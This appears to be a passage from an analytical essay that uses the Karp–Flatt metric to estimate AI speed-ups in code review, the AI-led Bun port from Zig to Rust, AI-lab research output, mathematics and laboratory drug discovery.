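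The people who still reviewed code did not become much faster at careful review. The share of pull requests on which a person wrote comments fell from about 39 to 21 per cent, but because volume grew, the number receiving such comments rose to about 1.7 times its earlier level. The number of reviewers grew nearly as much. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment. Human capacity for careful review was still limited, but the company stopped requiring such review for every change.

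This counts as a speed-up only if the software is as good as before. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These checks would miss slow damage, such as code that becomes harder to maintain. By the end, about 90 per cent of pull requests carried the company's label for AI authorship, so AI was writing most of the code. Engineers still directed the work, which makes this an AI-assisted project with one redesigned stage.

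Other studies also find that review can become longer or lighter. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which people went through 11.8 per cent more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code. These extra rounds are overhead in Karp and Flatt's sense. However, *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that when a person used AI to write a pull request for an open-source project, developers usually closed it without any explicit review. An average over reviewed changes therefore leaves out the changes that nobody reviewed.

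### The Bun port

A project that its developer organised around AI agents from the start went much faster. Bun is a set of tools for building and running JavaScript programs. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used Anthropic's Claude to translate it from the programming language Zig to Rust, whose compiler catches many of the memory errors that had been a problem in Bun. Sumner (2026) says in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that the port took 11 days from the start to the merge into the main codebase. He thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year, which implies a speed-up of about 33 times.

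Sumner first spent about three hours working out with Claude how to convert Zig patterns into Rust, and had it write a guide. Agents then proposed how Rust should manage each piece of memory, and other agents criticised the proposals. After a trial on 3 files, he set the agents to work on all 1,448. Two minutes later they were undoing one another's changes, so he banned the commands responsible. He divided the work among four separate copies of the code, each with 16 agents. For every agent writing code, at least two others looked for reasons the code would fail. These reviewers saw only the proposed change, not the reasoning behind it.

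According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the agents rewrote the 535,496 lines in about two days, then spent about 12 hours fixing some 1,600 compiler errors. Most of the remaining time went on making the tests pass on every type of computer Bun supports. No person could have read a million new lines in that time. Sumner relied on Bun's existing tests, which make about a million checks and do not depend on the language Bun is written in. He read the agents' output for signs of trouble, and when they made a mistake, he changed their instructions instead of correcting the code by hand.

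The Karp–Flatt metric gives an impossible negative serial fraction for this project. Going from 3 engineers to 64 agents multiplies the workforce by 21, and a speed-up of 33 with N at 21 gives a serial fraction of about −0.02. Counting each agent as one engineer understates N, because agents write faster than people and work all night. Nobody measured how much faster each agent was, so there is no sound way to calculate N.

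The speed-up also depends on when the project counts as finished. At the merge, Sumner was confident enough to commit to the new code, but not to release it. His team then completed 11 rounds of security review, and by July it had found and fixed 19 faults that the port had introduced. Bun (2026) announced version 1.4, which contains the Rust code, on 20 August, 14 weeks after the merge. If a human port had needed the same 14 weeks after its year of work, the whole project would have taken 463 days, compared with 109 for the AI-led port. That is a speed-up of 4.2, and even an instant port would raise it only to 4.7. These speed-ups are probably too low, because version 1.4 also contains many new features, so testing the port explains only part of the delay.

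The year of human work is Sumner's estimate, and nobody carried out a human port for comparison. He works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used one of its models before its public release. Even if three engineers could have finished the port in three months, the speed-up, measured up to the merge, would still be about 8.

The port suited agents unusually well because the old program specified what the new one should do, and the team had built up the tests over years. A developer creating a new product has no such specification and has to find out what users want. The agents did nearly all the writing and checking, while Sumner chose the goal and designed the process, so the project was AI-led in its execution but not in its planning. He says the team would never have given up a year of other improvements to do the port by hand. The port also resembles Gustafson's larger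 jobs in that the alternative was not to attempt it.

### AI companies' figures on their own research

By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour agent workdays for each human workday, according to company figures that DeBardeleben cites. If an agent's workday were worth as much as a person's, the organisation's total labour would be 4.1 times its human labour. According to the same figures, staff are contributing code more quickly, and those who run experiments now run more of them on average than ever before. These are early figures, and extra computing power may explain part of the rise in experiments.

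None of these figures measures how much faster a research project went. With N at 4.1, the serial fraction would be 0.78 if research went 1.2 times as fast and 0.12 if it went 3 times as fast. An independent estimate of how long comparable projects took before and after would narrow this range far more than a better count of agent workdays would.

The eightfold rise in code and fourfold rise in output at Anthropic, described in the first section, imply a serial fraction of 0.14, much lower than on GitHub. The fourfold gain is a guess by employees of a company that sells the tool, so optimism could easily explain the difference. People still direct much of the research at both companies, so these figures mainly measure AI-assisted work.

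### Mathematics

Mathematics has almost no physical stages. If such stages are what limits AI elsewhere, mathematicians should see the largest speed-ups.

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model that it had given about 4,000 open problems. DeBardeleben reports that the manuscripts form 372 families of related results, and that an average result took the equivalent of three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, then the company's most intensive consumer service. The three hours measure computing, and the elapsed time may have been different. The work seems to have been AI-led from question to draft, but the model did not choose the questions, and the release is not a timed comparison with mathematicians.

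Many of the proofs come with versions in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step. A person still has to confirm that the Lean statement matches the original problem, which should take much less time than following the proof. Manuscripts without a Lean version may contain errors, so other mathematicians have to read them closely.

Suppose a specialist needs a week to check one manuscript. Checking all 722 would take one person about 14 years, but a hundred specialists could finish in under two months. Developers could also shorten this queue with better automatic verification. If a single proof would have taken a mathematician six months to find, the week of checking is about a twenty-seventh of the total time, so finding the proof faster could speed up the work by at most a factor of about 27.

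Checking is easier in the degree–diameter problem, which asks for the largest network in which no point has more than a given number of links and any point can reach any other within a given number of steps. A computer can count the links and steps, so checking a record takes little human judgement. A public table tracks the best known network for 126 combinations of the two limits. Its log lists 192 new records in 2026 up to 7 October, spread across 80 of the combinations, an average of more than two each.

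DeBardeleben warns that reporting in earlier years was incomplete and that the timing does not prove AI caused the increase. The count also combines work by people who used AI as a search tool with any work that AI systems led. Still, it shows how quickly results can follow one another when nobody has to wait for a referee or an instrument.

The mathematics results do not show whether more agents help with a single difficult problem. OpenAI used as many as 10,000 agents for a claimed proof about the equations of fluid flow, but a successful run of that size does not by itself test Liang's argument that extra copies do not speed up insight. Testing it would require a comparison with a smaller group working on the same problem.

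### Automated laboratories and drug discovery

Reported speed-ups are much smaller when a project involves physical lab work. Hebenstreit and colleagues describe an AI system, BioResearcher, that reportedly went from searching the literature to running computational experiments in about 8 hours. This usually takes 7 to 14 weeks, so the system was about 150 to 300 times as fast. They also describe a robotic chemistry system that made 20 compounds in 72 hours, compared with 120 hours by hand, a speed-up of 1.67 times.

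Even without a value for N, the chemistry result puts an upper limit of 0.6 on the serial fraction, because the serial part can have taken at most 72 of the original 120 hours. The fraction was lower if the rest of the work took up some of those 72 hours. The robots might also have spent part of that time waiting for one another, in which case better scheduling could reduce the total further.

A laboratory system's hourly rate can leave out long waits. One system picks 2,000 bacterial colonies an hour, more than 20 times the manual rate, but the colonies have to grow first. If a study needs three days of growth and then one day of picking, faster picking can shorten it by at most a quarter.

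AI systems also do not lead most of this work. In tests of Google's Co-Scientist, which proposes and ranks biomedical hypotheses, human experts chose which proposals to try in the laboratory, as DeBardeleben notes. The chemistry robots automated the making of a set of compounds, but the reported times don't show that AI planned the research. BioResearcher comes closer to an AI-led project, but it does not run physical experiments. There is therefore least evidence about projects like the example, in which AI would have to lead the work and wait for apparatus and buildings.

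Drug development combines both problems. One company claims that AI cut the time from the start of discovery to a preclinical candidate, a compound ready for the studies that precede human trials, from at least 5 or 6 years to 18 months, a speed-up of 3.3 to 4 times. The longer time is a benchmark for other projects, not a measurement of the same project without AI. Hebenstreit and colleagues also cite industry reports of smaller speed-ups, 1.3 to 2 times, over roughly the same stage. In both cases, AI assisted human-run drug companies.

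The 18 months include no clinical time. If a drug would otherwise take 10 to 15 years and the later stages take as long as before, saving 3.5 to 4.5 years speeds up the whole process by a factor of 1.3 to 1.8. The speed-up of the clinical stage remains unknown. AI could shorten the average time to a successful drug without shortening any trial if its candidates failed less often, because companies would have to start again less often. Showing that they fail less often would require putting many candidates through trials that last for years.
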